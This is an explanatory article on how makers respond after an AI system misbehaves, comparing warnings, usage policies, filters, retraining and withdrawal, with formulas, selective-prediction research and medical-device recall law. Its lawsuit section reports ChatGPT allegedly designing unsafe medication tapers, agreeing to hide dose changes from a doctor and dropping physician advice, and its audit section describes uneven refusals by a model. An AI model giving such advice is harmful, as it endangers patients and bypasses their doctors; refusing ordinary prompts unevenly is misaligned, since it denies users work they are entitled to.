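# Narrowing an AI system's declared scope after misbehavior is found: when it controls risk and when it only shifts liability

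## What can be changed after an AI system is found to misbehave?

The declared scope of an AI system is what its maker says about the system's purpose, permitted users and conditions of use. It appears in advertisements, instructions, contracts and the small print under a chat window. Regulators use a narrower concept, the *intended use* (*intended purpose* in EU law), which is the use for which the maker supplies a product. They determine it from labels, instructions and promotion. Companies that run general chatbots put many of their limits into a *usage policy*, a set of rules for users that is usually part of the contract. For automated driving functions, car makers specify an *operational design domain*, the roads, speeds, weather and other conditions for which engineers designed the function.

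When a system misbehaves after release, its maker can repair it, withdraw it, or narrow its declared scope so that the situation in which it misbehaves no longer counts as proper use. Narrowing is usually the fastest, since a company can rewrite a policy without changing the system. It can protect people if users learn of the new limit and keep to it. Otherwise, users may carry on as before, and the only change is that the maker can cite the policy when someone is hurt.

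### A chatbot that gives dangerous dosing advice

Suppose people with epilepsy ask a general-purpose chatbot how to reduce their medication, and it sometimes gives them a schedule that lowers the dose too fast. This can cause seizures, which can be fatal. The maker learns of the fault and has to decide what to do.

Families have already sued over such cases. *Woman Dies After ChatGPT Coached Her to Decrease Dose of Medication* (Dupré, 2026) reports on the suit over Bowen Wan, a 31-year-old software engineer in Seattle who died of a seizure. Her parents allege that ChatGPT designed the tapering schedule for the drug that was keeping her alive (Law360, *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*). By 2025 Wan was exchanging more than 1,500 messages a week with the chatbot, which she regarded as a friend. She asked whether the two of them could cut her antidepressant pills without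 telling her doctor, and ChatGPT reportedly assured her that they could. Another family sued over Sam Nelson, who died in May 2025 at age 19. His parents say that ChatGPT encouraged him to take Xanax for nausea caused by kratom, a herbal product with opioid-like effects, and that this combination together with alcohol killed him (Insurance Journal, *California Suit Claims OpenAI Chatbot Gave Advice That Led to Fatal Overdose*, 2026). All of these details come from complaints, which give only one side's account.

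The easiest change for the maker of the imaginary chatbot is to add a warning, either as a fixed line on the screen or as a sentence in the answer telling the patient to ask a doctor. The model still produces the same schedule, so the warning reduces harm only if the patient reads it, believes it and acts on it. A warning that the model itself generates may also disappear as the exchange goes on. In a July 2026 lawsuit over a near-fatal pulmonary embolism (a blood clot in the lung), the plaintiff alleges that ChatGPT at first told him to see a physician, then dropped the advice in later conversations and suggested specific drug regimens, according to EMARKETER's *New ChatGPT medical advice lawsuit tests limits of AI health disclaimers*.

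The maker could also write a new usage policy that forbids asking the chatbot for a personal dose, so a user who asks breaks a contract. Or it could narrow the intended use by taking health out of its advertising and describing the chatbot as a tool for writing and general information, which may determine whether a regulator treats it as a medical device. Neither step changes the model, so a patient who asks the same question as before still gets the same dosing schedule.

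The warning, the policy and the narrower intended use are all *declared restrictions*, limits that exist only in words and work only if people follow them. Their effect depends on the *compliance rate*, the share of newly excluded uses that actually stop. If patients held 1,000 dosing conversations a day before the new policy and hold 900 afterwards, the compliance rate is 10%. The remaining 900 are now *foreseeable misuse*, use outside the declared scope that the maker could reasonably expect. The maker has strong reason to expect it here, because it learned of the fault from conversations like these. A clause in the terms of service would probably do little for a user in Wan's position, who was already asking how to hide a dose change from her doctor.

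The maker can also add a filter, a second program that blocks dosing questions or answers that contain doses. This is an *enforced restriction*, a limit that the system or its supplier applies whether or not the user cooperates. It applies even if the patient hasn't read anything. But the filter doesn't fix the fault, and a question worded so that the filter misses it will produce the same schedule. The filter will also block some helpful answers.

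A restriction on who can use a system may be enforced or only stated. The maker enforces it by checking users' medical licences before giving dosing answers, but not by asking them to tick a box saying that they are clinicians. The maker also has to exclude the right people. Even a perfectly enforced age limit of 18 would not have kept out Nelson or Wan.

Retraining changes the model itself. If it succeeds, the same patient asking the same question gets a safe answer or a refusal. That makes it a *repair*, a change that makes the system itself misbehave less in the same situation. To the patient, a refusal from a retrained model looks the same as a refusal from a filter. The difference matters when somebody reaches the model by another route, such as a different company's app that runs on the same model without the filter, because the repair would still apply there. Retraining can fail, or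 it can fix the question that the engineers tested but not similar ones.

Rollback puts the previous version back into service, which helps only if the fault arrived with the latest update. *Withdrawal*, taking the system or the faulty version out of use, is the only response certain to end bad dosing advice from this chatbot, but it also ends everything else the chatbot did, some of which was valuable. ChatGPT reportedly saved one man's life by sending him to an emergency department with rhabdomyolysis, a dangerous breakdown of muscle.

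When patients lose access to the chatbot, some will call a pharmacist and some will open a rival chatbot. This *displacement*, the movement of excluded users to another product, may leave them safer or in more danger, and there is reason to worry about the rivals. Science News' *Real-world medical questions stump AI chatbots* reports that ECRI, a patient-safety nonprofit, named the medical use of AI chatbots the most significant health technology hazard for 2026. It also covers a study in which researchers judged none of the language models they tested ready for direct patient care. Every response on the list leaves some *residual risk*, the expected harm that remains after a measure, counting harm to the people who moved elsewhere.

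Companies often combine responses, and it then takes some care to tell which one reduces the risk. When the Nelson family sued OpenAI, a company spokesperson said the conversations took place on an earlier version of ChatGPT that is no longer available, as quoted in Engadget's *Family sues OpenAI, alleging ChatGPT advice led to accidental overdose*. Withdrawing that version means nobody can now get advice from it. The spokesperson also said that ChatGPT is not a substitute for medical care, which declares a scope but doesn't change the answers any version gives. Neither statement shows whether the current version would handle Nelson's questions better.

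### Deployment corrections

*Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023), from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, is the standard source for the idea that AI companies should prepare such responses in advance. It starts from the premise that testing before release will miss some problems, because some dangers appear only when a model interacts with real users and other software, and users keep finding ways to extend a model after release. The paper therefore borrows incident response from cybersecurity and lists ways a developer can restrict a model already in service. It relies heavily on a list of safety controls that Shevlane and colleagues had published earlier that year. The paper focuses on catastrophes on the scale of several million deaths, but most of the measures apply just as well to a bad tapering schedule.

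| Class | Measures in O'Brien and colleagues | What it could mean for the dosing fault |
|---|---|---|
| 1. User-based restrictions | Blocklists and allowlists | Only verified clinicians get dosing answers |
| 2. Access frequency limits | Caps on calls, prompts, end users or applications | Patients can send fewer messages an hour |
| 3. Capability or feature restrictions | Shorter memory within a conversation, session resets, limits on fine-tuning, output filtering, removal of dangerous capabilities, limits on planning and autonomy | A filter blocks doses, or retraining changes the answer |
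| 4. Use-case restrictions | A policy against high-stakes applications (4a), a "narrowed" model (4b), limits on the tools a model can use (4c) | The policy forbids dosing questions, or the company replaces the general chatbot with a narrower one |
| 5. Shutdown | Removal from the market, powering off, decommissioning, a moratorium on re-release | The chatbot goes offline |

Not every class of change suits every fault. Frequency limits make sense where harm grows with volume, and O'Brien and colleagues give the mass production of misinformation as an example. They look weak for dosing, because one bad schedule is enough to harm a patient.

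The fourth class combines two technical changes with a written policy, which is a problem for anyone asking about harm. Measure 4b fine-tunes a version of the model for one application, leaving it less capable of general use. Measure 4c cuts the model off from web browsing or from other software. Both restrict even users who have never heard of them. Measure 4a is the written policy. The company can ban or otherwise penalise users who break it, so it can have some effect, but the company can use that power only if it knows who its customers are and notices the breach. O'Brien and colleagues say that 4a requires "Know-Your-Customer" procedures, meaning identity checks of the kind that banks carry out. Penalties are also poorly suited to the dosing case. To catch a patient asking for a dose, the company has to recognise the question, and if it can do that in time, it could block the answer.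 If it notices only afterwards, any penalty comes when the patient already has the schedule.

So a company could truthfully announce a "use-case restriction" after only editing a web page. The third class also mixes different measures, since output filtering leaves the fault in the model while retraining tries to remove it. According to a footnote in the paper, the usual method, training on human feedback, steers a model away from dangerous outputs but does not directly delete the capability. The taxonomy is still valid, since it groups restrictions by what a developer limits (users, volume, abilities or purposes). But predicting harm requires knowing what makes the limit hold, and that can differ within a single class.

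Most of these limits depend on the developer controlling access to the model, and O'Brien and colleagues confine their proposals to models that a developer serves through its own interface. For open-source models, whose files anyone can download and run, they call the restrictions "largely unenforceable". The developer of such a model cannot block users' accounts or shut down a server to stop its use. It can still forbid dosing advice in the licence, but that is again only a declared restriction.

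The paper also gives reasons a company might avoid the stronger measures. A shutdown can break the applications that customers built on a model and send those customers to a competitor. Microsoft pulled its chatbot Tay after 16 hours and Meta pulled its science model Galactica after three days, both before many people depended on them. A company whose model is used in hospitals or power grids will hesitate longer to shut it down. Good engineering practice puts designing out a hazard ahead of reacting to accidents, but a company under commercial pressure may prefer a written prohibition because it is about the cheapest measure in the table.

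### What companies do, as the news reports it

The five classes describe what developers could do, as does the best-known larger catalogue, *Mapping AI Risk Mitigations*. For that paper, Saeri, George, Graham and colleagues (2025) extracted 831 measures from published documents and fitted 815 of them (98%) into a taxonomy. Because the documents were proposals and frameworks, they could not show how companies behave once something has gone wrong.

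In March 2026 a team funded by North Macedonia's education ministry tried to fill that gap with press coverage. It pooled 9,705 news articles from three collections, including the AI Incident Database and the AIAAIC Repository, which both gather reports of AI failures and harms. A language model, GPT-5-mini, read each article and listed the actions that anyone had taken in response. The model then proposed categories in batches, and the researchers checked them by hand against the taxonomy of Saeri and colleagues, adding new categories where none fit. The final analysis covered 6,893 articles, about 71%; most of the others mentioned no response. GPT-5-mini gave each article in the final analysis up to five labels from a set of 32, for 23,994 labels in all.

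Nine of the 32 labels were new, and they account for 9,629 of the assignments, or 40%. The team calls this a 67% expansion of the older taxonomy. That percentage is 9,629 divided by the 14,365 assignments under existing labels, so it reflects how often the new labels were used. Because the new labels also cover lawsuits, fines, compensation, investigations, staff training and denials, the figure is not a count of restrictions.

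Two of the new labels concern restrictions. *System and feature restrictions* are technical or product-level actions that limit, disable or remove what a system can do, such as switching off a feature, blocking a class of questions or withdrawing a model. *Usage and access limitations* are organisational or operational actions that restrict or pause use in particular places or settings, such as halting a launch in one country or keeping a system out of high-risk sectors. In the dosing case, the filter is a system restriction, and a decision to stop supplying the chatbot to clinics is a usage limitation. These labels separate technical limits from verbal ones better than the fourth class of O'Brien and colleagues does, but they still mix the two. The team's examples of system restrictions include "self-imposed abstention", a promise not to use AI for certain tasks, which is a verbal limit.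 A usage limitation may be verbal, such as a contract term, or technical, such as a block on every connection from a country.

The most telling addition, *Avoidance and Denial*, covers companies that reject responsibility, intent or the existence of harm, and that answer a complaint by repeating their legal position or existing policies. The team describes this as managing risk by limiting liability, with no direct effect on the harm. A maker that responded to a dosing death by quoting its existing terms of service would fall into this category. If it added one sentence to those terms, a coder could reasonably reclassify the response under usage limitations, even though the chatbot would give the next patient the same dosing schedule.

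These numbers call for some caution because they cover only what journalists chose to write about and miss repairs that no newspaper noticed. One language model extracted the actions, drafted the categories and assigned the labels. The researchers reviewed 300 randomly chosen classifications and found that rewording the prompt shifted the shares of the categories by only 1 to 3%. This suggests that the labels are consistent, but it is weaker evidence that they are accurate, since the same model could make the same mistake under every wording. The researchers also defined accuracy as agreement among themselves. "Mitigation" is used loosely here, since an apology, a lawsuit and a flat denial can all count towards the 71% of articles with a response. This helps reconcile that figure with *Who is Responsible When AI Fails?* (2025), a study of 202 privacy and ethical incidents that found only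 a few legal actions and corrective measures.

The labels also don't record whether any response worked. The team's worked example is a newspaper article about YouTube Kids, the video service's app for children. GPT-5-mini drew nine entries from it, including an apology, the removal of more than 50 channels, tighter enforcement of the rules and new age limits on some videos. Yet the article's headline was that the app was still showing disturbing videos. A maker facing the dosing fault could issue a warning, adopt a new policy, add a filter and retrain the model, and receive a label for each. The labels would not show which of these changes alters what happens to the next patient who asks about a dose.

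## How much harm does a narrower scope prevent?

To find out which change would best protect future patients, the maker has to estimate how many harmful failures would remain after each one. After a restriction, failures can come from uses the maker still permits, excluded uses that continue anyway, and uses that have moved to another product. The formula below adds up the failures from all three sources. It is this reference's own illustration, not an established standard.

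$$F = N_{\text{in}}\,p_{\text{in}} + N_{\text{out}}\,(1-c)\,p_{\text{out}} + N_{\text{out}}\,c\,d\,q$$

$F$ is the expected number of harmful failures over some period, such as a year. $N_{\text{in}}$ and $N_{\text{out}}$ are the numbers of uses inside and outside the new scope, and $p_{\text{in}}$ and $p_{\text{out}}$ are the shares of those uses that end in a harmful failure. The compliance rate is $c$. Of the uses that stop, a share $d$ moves to a substitute, which fails at the rate $q$. Before the restriction, $c$ is zero, so the third term is zero and the second term includes every use outside the future scope.

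### A worked example

Suppose the chatbot handles a million conversations a year (all the numbers here are invented). Of these, 900,000 are about ordinary matters, and 0.01% of them go harmfully wrong, which makes 90 failures. The other 100,000 are about doses, and 1% of them go harmfully wrong, which makes 1,000 failures. The total is 1,090 failures a year.

The maker first tries a usage policy that forbids dosing questions. Suppose this stops 8% of the dosing conversations, near the upper end of the reductions that followed when US regulators narrowed the label of the heartburn drug cisapride. The remaining 92,000 produce 920 failures. Adding the 90 from ordinary use gives 1,010, so the policy prevents about 7% of the harm.

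A filter that stops 95% of dosing conversations does far better. Only 5,000 get through, producing 50 failures, and the total falls to 140.

Suppose the maker retrains the model instead. The retraining cuts the dosing failure rate by 80%, to 0.2%, but doubles the failure rate everywhere else, to 0.02%. Dosing conversations now produce 200 failures and ordinary ones 180, for a total of 380. A restriction would match that total if its compliance rate $c$ satisfied 90 + 1,000 × (1 − $c$) = 380, which gives 71%. The filter easily exceeds that rate, but the usage policy would have to be about nine times as effective as it was.

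### When users go elsewhere

These totals assume that nobody who stops asking the chatbot gets bad advice from another source. Suppose instead that half of the stopped conversations move to a rival chatbot that fails 2% of the time. The filter stops 95,000 conversations, so 47,500 move to the rival and produce 950 failures. With the 140 failures that remain on the original chatbot, the total is 1,090, the same as before the filter.

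| Measure | Failures without displacement | Failures if half the stopped uses move to a substitute failing at 2% |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 1,090 | 1,090 |
| Usage policy, $c$ = 8% | 1,010 | 1,090 |
| Filter, $c$ = 95% | 140 | 1,090 |
| Retraining, if the model still answers | 380 | 380 |

The policy and the filter end up level because the number of failures that a restriction prevents is

$$N_{\text{out}}\,c\,(p_{\text{out}} - d\,q)$$

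Compliance determines how big the change is, but the change is an improvement only if $d\,q$ is smaller than $p_{\text{out}}$. If the rival failed 3% of the time, the strictly enforced filter would raise the total to 1,565, while the policy, which most people ignore, would raise it only to 1,130. The values of $d$ and $q$ may also differ between measures. For example, a patient who heeds a warning to ask a doctor may well ask one, while a patient blocked by a filter may open another app.

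Real values of $c$ and $d$ are hard to find, but US age-verification laws offer one estimate. Since 2023, 25 states have passed laws that led prominent pornography sites to block local visitors. Brown, Davis and Pope (2026), in *Can Online Activity Be Regulated?*, tracked individual people's browsing. Of every 100 hours that people had spent on the top sites before the blocks, about 50 were on sites that later blocked them. Of those 50 hours, 30 continued through VPNs, which disguise a user's location, 10 moved to sites without restrictions, and 10 stopped. This gives a compliance rate ($c$) of 40% and a displacement share ($d$) of one half. More than half of the excluded use continued even though the sites themselves enforced the restriction. With these values and a rival that fails as often as the original chatbot (1%), the dosing restriction would leave 890 failures.

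*Age Verification and Public Adaptation*, from New York University's Center for Social Media and Politics, gives further evidence of this. Three months after one such law passed, searches for a large site that complied had fallen by about 51%, while searches for a large site that did not comply had risen by 48.1%. The percentages have different baselines, so they don't give a value for $d$.

The best-known evidence of displacement measured in deaths rather than browsing hours concerns the opioid painkiller OxyContin, which its maker reformulated in August 2010 to make it harder to abuse. Evans, Lieber and Power (2019), in *How the Reformulation of OxyContin Ignited the Heroin Epidemic*, found that heroin deaths began to climb the next month, and climbed faster in areas where heroin had been easier to get. They estimated that one heroin death replaced each opioid death the reformulation prevented,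 which means that $d\,q$ in the formula had risen to equal $p_{\text{out}}$.

Repairing a product can also push people to alternatives, since the OxyContin change altered the drug itself and not just its label. The last row of the table therefore holds only if the retrained chatbot still gives patients an answer they want. If retraining teaches it to refuse, patients have the same reason to leave as they would with a filter.

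The balance can also change over time. The economist Abby Alpert, who reached a similar conclusion about OxyContin in separate research, told the American Economic Association that the reformulation might still prove beneficial later if fewer people start abusing the drug. The formula would leave out that benefit because it covers a single period with a fixed number of uses.

### Whose harm counts, and how much

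So far every failure has counted equally. Multiplying each term by the average harm of that kind of failure accounts for severity. If a dosing failure is 100 times as harmful as an ordinary one, a restriction needs a compliance rate of about 80%, rather than 71%, to match the repair, because the repair's side effect now matters very little.

Repair does worse in the reverse case, where failures in ordinary use are ten times as harmful as dosing failures. The harm before any change is 1,900 units. The repair raises it to 2,000 by doubling the failures in ordinary use, while the usage policy that hardly anyone follows lowers it to 1,820. Even a weak restriction can therefore prevent more harm than a repair that damages something important.

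Severity also has to include harm to people who are not users. A patient who has a seizure while driving can injure a pedestrian. If each dosing failure hurts one other person on average, 1,930 people are still harmed under the usage policy, but a maker that counts only its own users will find 1,010. Some readers may discount the harm to a user who ignores a clear warning, because that user has accepted the risk, but this reasoning doesn't apply to the pedestrian, who has no way to comply with the policy and depends on the driver to do so.

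Another problem with counting all excluded uses as equally dangerous is that the people who comply with a restriction may be those least at risk. Suppose 80,000 of the dosing conversations come from cautious people and fail 0.25% of the time, while 20,000 come from people in serious trouble and fail 4% of the time, still giving 1,000 failures in total. If a policy stops half of all dosing conversations, and all of those are from the cautious group, it prevents 125 failures, compared with 500 if every conversation were equally risky. A user in Wan's position probably isn't in the cautious group. A compliance rate measured in conversations may therefore overstate the harm prevented, particularly for declared restrictions.

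### Conditions for an adequate restriction

A narrower scope controls the risk adequately only if six conditions hold. Most of them follow from the terms of the formula.

1. The fault stays within a region that the maker can identify. A restriction leaves $N_{\text{in}}\,p_{\text{in}}$ untouched, so those failures are a floor. If ordinary conversations failed at 0.1% instead of 0.01%, 900 failures would remain even if every dosing question stopped. Faults in AI models may well spread beyond the situation in which somebody first noticed them.

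2. Somebody can recognise the region during use. With a declared restriction this falls to the user, who may not realise that a question about "cutting down" is a dosing question. With a filter it falls to software, which makes mistakes in both directions. A filter that wrongly blocks 2% of ordinary conversations turns away 18,000 of them and prevents about two failures by doing so.

3. Compliance is high enough for the target. If $F_0$ is the number of failures beforehand and $T$ the most that the maker will accept, then $c$ must be at least $(F_0 - T)\,/\,[N_{\text{out}}(p_{\text{out}} - d\,q)]$, provided that $d\,q$ is below $p_{\text{out}}$. For a target of 200 failures without displacement, this comes to 89%.

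4. Displacement is harmless or nearly so. If half the stopped uses move to a substitute that fails 1% of the time, the same target requires a compliance rate of 178%. No restriction can reach it, however strict, although the substitute is no worse than the original.

5. The lost benefit is acceptable. The filter stops 95,000 dosing conversations, of which 950 would have ended in harm. The other 94,050 would not have, so the maker gives up 99 harmless conversations for each failure it prevents. That is a good bargain if the failure is a fatal seizure and most of the other patients can phone a pharmacist. It is a poor one if the failure is an upset stomach, or if many of the patients have nobody else to ask.

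6. Somebody measures the result. Until then $c$, $d$ and $q$ are guesses. The maker can count dosing questions before and after the change, but it usually can't see where people went, so measuring displacement takes surveys or outside data of the kind that Brown and colleagues used.

The compliance rate needed depends on how harmful failures are, so 50% might be enough where they are mild, but even 95% might be too low where they can kill bystanders.

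### What selective prediction adds

Computer scientists have long studied a narrower version of this trade-off. In *selective prediction* a model answers some inputs and declines others, usually because it is unsure. El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010), in *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification*, trace the idea to work by Chow in 1957 and 1970 and supply the definitions that later papers build on. Their selective classifier is a pair $(f, g)$. The function $f$ gives an answer to an input $X$, and $g(X)$ is 1 if the system releases the answer and 0 if it declines. (Values in between mean that it answers with that probability.) *Coverage* is the average share of inputs that get an answer:

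$$\Phi(f,g) = E[g(X)]$$

*Selective risk* is the average loss on the inputs that the system accepts:

$$R(f,g) = \frac{E[\ell(f(X),Y)\,g(X)]}{\Phi(f,g)}$$

Here $E$ is the average over the inputs the system receives, $Y$ is the correct answer, and the loss $\ell$ is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. In the simplest case, selective risk is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of answers given.

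*Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (Geifman and El-Yaniv, 2017) extended this approach to deep networks. The method gives each input a confidence score, and the system answers only if the score reaches a threshold. The user sets a target error rate, and the method searches for a threshold that meets it with high probability. On a standard set of small photographs, one network misclassified about 6.5% of images when it answered every time. With a target of 1%, it answered for 78.6% of the images and misclassified 0.92% of those.

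In the dosing example with the filter and no displacement, the chatbot handles 905,000 of a million conversations, so coverage is 90.5%. It fails in 140 of them, so selective risk is 140 / 905,000, or about 0.015%, down from 0.109%. Selective prediction is usually meant to decline the particular inputs that the model would get wrong, whereas a narrower scope excludes a whole topic, so the filter also stops many harmless conversations. A good enough confidence score would stop fewer of them.

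*Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (Salem, Pontes and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of confidence scores on science exam questions. The small model Qwen3-4B got 12.6% wrong when it answered every question. With a single confidence threshold, it answered 84.9% of the questions and got 7.0% of those wrong. With a stricter scheme that set separate thresholds for easy, medium and hard questions, it answered 47.8% and got 1.8% of those wrong. Compared with answering every question, the stricter scheme removes about 117 wrong answers per 1,000 questions but also withholds about 405 right ones.

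A score that works on one kind of question may not work on another. *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (2026) tested models that check their own answers. When a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model answered 80% of the questions in a science test, its error rate was 27.1% with self-checking and 36.9% with a simpler score based on the model's average word probabilities. In a test built around common misconceptions, the difference was smaller, 39.5% against 44.4%, and a different probability score did better than self-checking.

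Salem and colleagues also show why one measurement isn't enough. They set a threshold to keep errors below 10% on an equal mix of easy, medium and hard questions, then raised the share of hard questions to half. Errors exceeded the limit in 47% of trials. In another test, they kept the old threshold but changed the prompt so that the model reasoned step by step, and the error rate rose to 20.3%. Resetting the threshold on examples from the new prompt lowered the error rate to 6.7%, but coverage fell from 67.4% to 36.0%. A company that reports a filter's performance at launch can't assume the figure still holds after it changes its prompts or attracts different users.

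### The people a system turns away

An error rate is also hard to interpret without knowing coverage, the share of questions the model answers. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain*, illustrate this with two hypothetical models. One answers 5% of questions and gets 99% of those right; the other answers 80% and gets 90% right. The first has the lower error rate, but the second might match it if it answered only the 5% it was surest of. Even declining questions at random reduces wrong answers per question asked, without any improvement in judgment. Zhang and colleagues therefore compare models at equal coverage, where a lower error rate can come only from answering better or from choosing better what to decline. These correspond roughly to repair and restriction, and they can work together. Training models for accuracy before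 applying a confidence threshold lowered the error rate in 81 of 90 comparisons, by 3.55 percentage points on average.

Comparing models at equal coverage is fair, but selective risk still leaves out everyone who got no answer. If half of the patients whom the filter blocks move to the rival that fails 2% of the time, the maker's coverage is still 90.5% and its selective risk still 0.015%. Neither number includes the 950 failures at the rival or the patients who give up and get no advice. A company could truthfully report that its error rate had fallen to a seventh of its earlier level, even if the public suffered exactly as many failures as before.

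The burden may also fall unevenly. *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (2020) showed that letting a model decline inputs generally raises its average accuracy but can widen the gap between groups, which the average alone doesn't show. Refusals can also cluster. In *HealMed* (2026), a medical test in nine languages, GPT-4o declined 0.44% of open-ended questions overall, but 1.5% of those in Swahili and 2% of those in Zulu. With 400 questions per language, these two languages account for 14 of about 16 refusals. The numbers are small, and the newer GPT-5.4 declined only 0.06% overall, but an average across languages would hide the pattern.

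Audits can miss even a large difference of this kind, because many discard refusals before scoring. In *Refusal Is Not Scored*, Kashif, Sadek and colleagues (2026) gave three small models prompts about people with mental health conditions in everyday situations, such as renting a room. Llama 3.1 refused 43 of 60 prompts about North Koreans and 20 of 60 about Americans, while the other two models refused none. Putting the refusals back into the audit did not help. One scoring tool, a list of biased words, had no matches in a polite refusal, so including refusals shrank the measured gap between the nationalities from a ratio of 2.16 to 1.95 and made the group refused more often look better treated. Language models used as judges did little better, because they scored one response at a time and could not compare groups. Kashif and colleagues recommend that audits report each group's refusal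 rate alongside its answer scores. For a dosing filter, refusal rates would show which patients it turns away most often, but not where those patients go next.

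## When is a new instruction accepted in place of a safer device?

Regulators expect medical device makers to address hazards in a fixed order. A maker should first remove the hazard through design. If it can't, it should add protection, and it should rely on informing users only for any remaining danger. Regulators have nevertheless accepted new instructions as the response to faults linked to dozens of deaths.

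### Design, then protection, then information

The order appears in ISO 14971, the international standard for managing the risks of medical devices, in a clause of the current edition called "Risk control option analysis" (ISO, 2019). *Risk control in the third edition of ISO 14971*, a guide from the British standards body BSI, gives the reuse of single-use devices as an example. A maker can remove the hazard by designing the device so that nobody can use it twice, or it can print a warning against reuse, which leaves the hazard in place and depends on the user. Protective measures, such as barriers around moving parts, radiation screens and alarms, rank between these two options.

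Narrowing the intended use is not one of these options. In BSI's account, the maker considers it much later, after applying its measures and estimating the residual risk again. If that risk is still too high and no further control is practicable, the maker may weigh it against the device's benefits. If the benefits don't outweigh it, the maker has to modify the device, restrict its intended use (for example, by excluding vulnerable patients) or abandon it. The maker must also verify that each measure works. A company that has only rewritten a policy would have to find out what users did afterward to verify that.

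EU law makes the order binding for medical devices. Annex I of *Regulation (EU) 2017/745 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2017), usually called the Medical Device Regulation, lists the steps "in the following order of priority". After release, manufacturers must keep reviewing reports from the market and, where necessary, change their measures in the same order. When a new fault is discovered, a manufacturer should therefore reconsider the design before turning to the label.

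Article 9(5) of the EU AI Act contains a similar list for AI systems it classes as high-risk. The table compares the two laws, using the AI Act's wording as of July 2026 from the European Commission's *Article 9*. The last column applies the steps to the chatbot with the dosing fault, although a general-purpose chatbot may not count as high-risk.

| Step | Medical Device Regulation, Annex I | AI Act, Article 9(5) | Dosing chatbot |
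|---|---|---|---|
| Design | Reduce risk as far as possible by safe design and manufacture | Reduce risk by design and development, as far as technically feasible | Retrain the model |
| Protection | Where appropriate, protect against risks that design cannot eliminate, with alarms if necessary | Where appropriate, mitigate and control those risks | Filter dosing questions |
| Information | Give warnings, precautions and contra-indications, and training where appropriate | Inform deployers (the organisations using the system) and train them where appropriate | Tell patients to ask a doctor |

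The AI Act leaves out the phrase about priority, which makes the order less explicit. The order still follows from the wording, because the second step covers only risks that the maker cannot eliminate.

The two laws also treat misuse differently. The Medical Device Regulation requires manufacturers to eliminate or control the risks of reasonably foreseeable misuse. Article 9(2) of the AI Act requires them to evaluate those risks, but its duty to adopt measures refers only to risks that arise when people use the system for its intended purpose. However, the design requirement in Article 9(5) covers every risk evaluated under Article 9(2). A maker that dropped dosing advice from its chatbot's intended purpose could argue that it no longer had to design that hazard out, and a regulator could cite Article 9(5) in reply.

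Regulators can't test the argument yet. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*, a recent amendment postponed the high-risk duties, which were due to apply from August 2026. They will now apply from December 2027 for systems under Annex III of the Act and from August 2028 for those under Annex I, which covers products already subject to other EU safety laws.

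### Why information comes last

Unlike a successful design change, a warning works only if the user receives, notices, understands, remembers and obeys it on every use. If each step succeeds 90% of the time, independently of the others, the warning works 59% of the time. Even a clinician who follows an instruction in 95% of procedures has only a 36% chance of following it in 20 procedures in a row.

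Protective measures, which rank in the middle, vary in how much they depend on people's responses. A barrier works even on someone who doesn't know about it, but an alarm helps only if somebody responds. Alarms therefore share some of the weakness of a declared restriction, even though they sound automatically.

The Medical Device Regulation gives the ranking without supporting measurements, so the evidence has to come from individual devices. One example suggests that instructions can help when the users are specialists. Leadless pacemakers are small capsules that doctors implant inside the heart, sometimes perforating its wall. The review *Leadless pacing* reports perforations in 1.8% of patients in an early study of the Micra device and 0.8% in a later one. The reviewers credit growing experience, revised implantation recommendations and possibly a preference for a different spot in the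 heart. Because these changed together, the recommendations' contribution is unknown. The reviewers still want heart surgeons on site, because 27.3% of perforations with leadless pacemakers required opening the chest.

A serious argument against insisting on a safer design is that some hazards come from the same feature as the benefit. A scalpel, for example, is dangerous because it cuts. The Medical Device Regulation allows for this by defining "as far as possible" to mean as far as the maker can reduce risk without worsening the balance of benefit and risk. For such a hazard, a careful instruction may be the best available measure. But it is hard to tell these hazards apart from ones that a maker could remove at some expense.

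### A recall that leaves the product in place

In the US, recalling a medical device can mean correcting it as well as taking it back. Chen, Teng and colleagues, in *Regulatory Insights From 27 Years of Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning–Enabled Medical Device Recalls*, quote the definition used by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices. A recall is a firm's "removal or correction" of a marketed product that breaks the laws the FDA enforces and against which the agency would take legal action. Firms usually start recalls voluntarily, though the FDA can order one.

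A *removal* takes the product away from where people use or sell it. A *correction* deals with the problem without doing so, and it can consist of a repair, an adjustment, an inspection or new labelling. The FDA also assigns each recall a class:

- Class I means a reasonable probability that the product will cause serious harm or death.
- Class II means that the product may cause temporary or reversible harm, or that serious harm is unlikely.
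- Class III means that the product is not likely to cause harm.

The class describes the danger and not the remedy, so a Class I recall may change nothing except the instructions.

The Impella, a miniature heart pump made by Abiomed, received new instructions instead of a safer design. Doctors thread it through a blood vessel into the heart, where it keeps blood moving during risky procedures or after the heart has begun to fail. The catheter that carries the pump can cut through the wall of the left ventricle, the heart's main pumping chamber. The FDA's *Abiomed Recalls the Instructions for Use for Impella Left Sided Blood Pumps* lists 66,390 affected devices in the US and 129 serious injuries, including 49 deaths. The FDA put the recall in Class I, its most serious category, but hospitals kept using the pumps.

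Abiomed's letter of December 27, 2023 told hospitals to:

- position the pump catheter carefully during procedures
- use imaging when advancing or twisting the catheter
- take special care with insertion if CPR is under way or the patient has a condition that raises the risk
- read the revised warnings in the instructions
- inform everyone in the hospital who needed to know, and any other hospital to which they had passed on a pump.

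Only the first three items concern how doctors handle the pump, and of those only the request for imaging is specific enough for a hospital to check easily. It would be hard to tell afterwards whether a surgeon had taken "special care". The letter also narrowed the conditions of use without excluding any group of patients.

### Was handling the problem?

An instruction is a natural remedy when the way people handle a device causes the harm. Handling was the official explanation for the Impella pump's risk. Fierce Biotech's *J&J's Abiomed sees serious Impella recall linked to heart perforations, 49 deaths* reports that nobody considered any part of the pump faulty and that the FDA's notice attributed the risk to "operator handling".

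Earlier reports to the FDA only partly support this. *Left ventricular perforation following impella® CP placement in a resuscitated STEMI patient* (Hajji, Abumayyaleh and colleagues, 2026) cites an analysis of 50 perforations that doctors and companies reported between 2009 and 2021. Twelve happened while someone was repositioning the pump. Tissue damaged by a heart attack was an underlying factor in 24% of cases.

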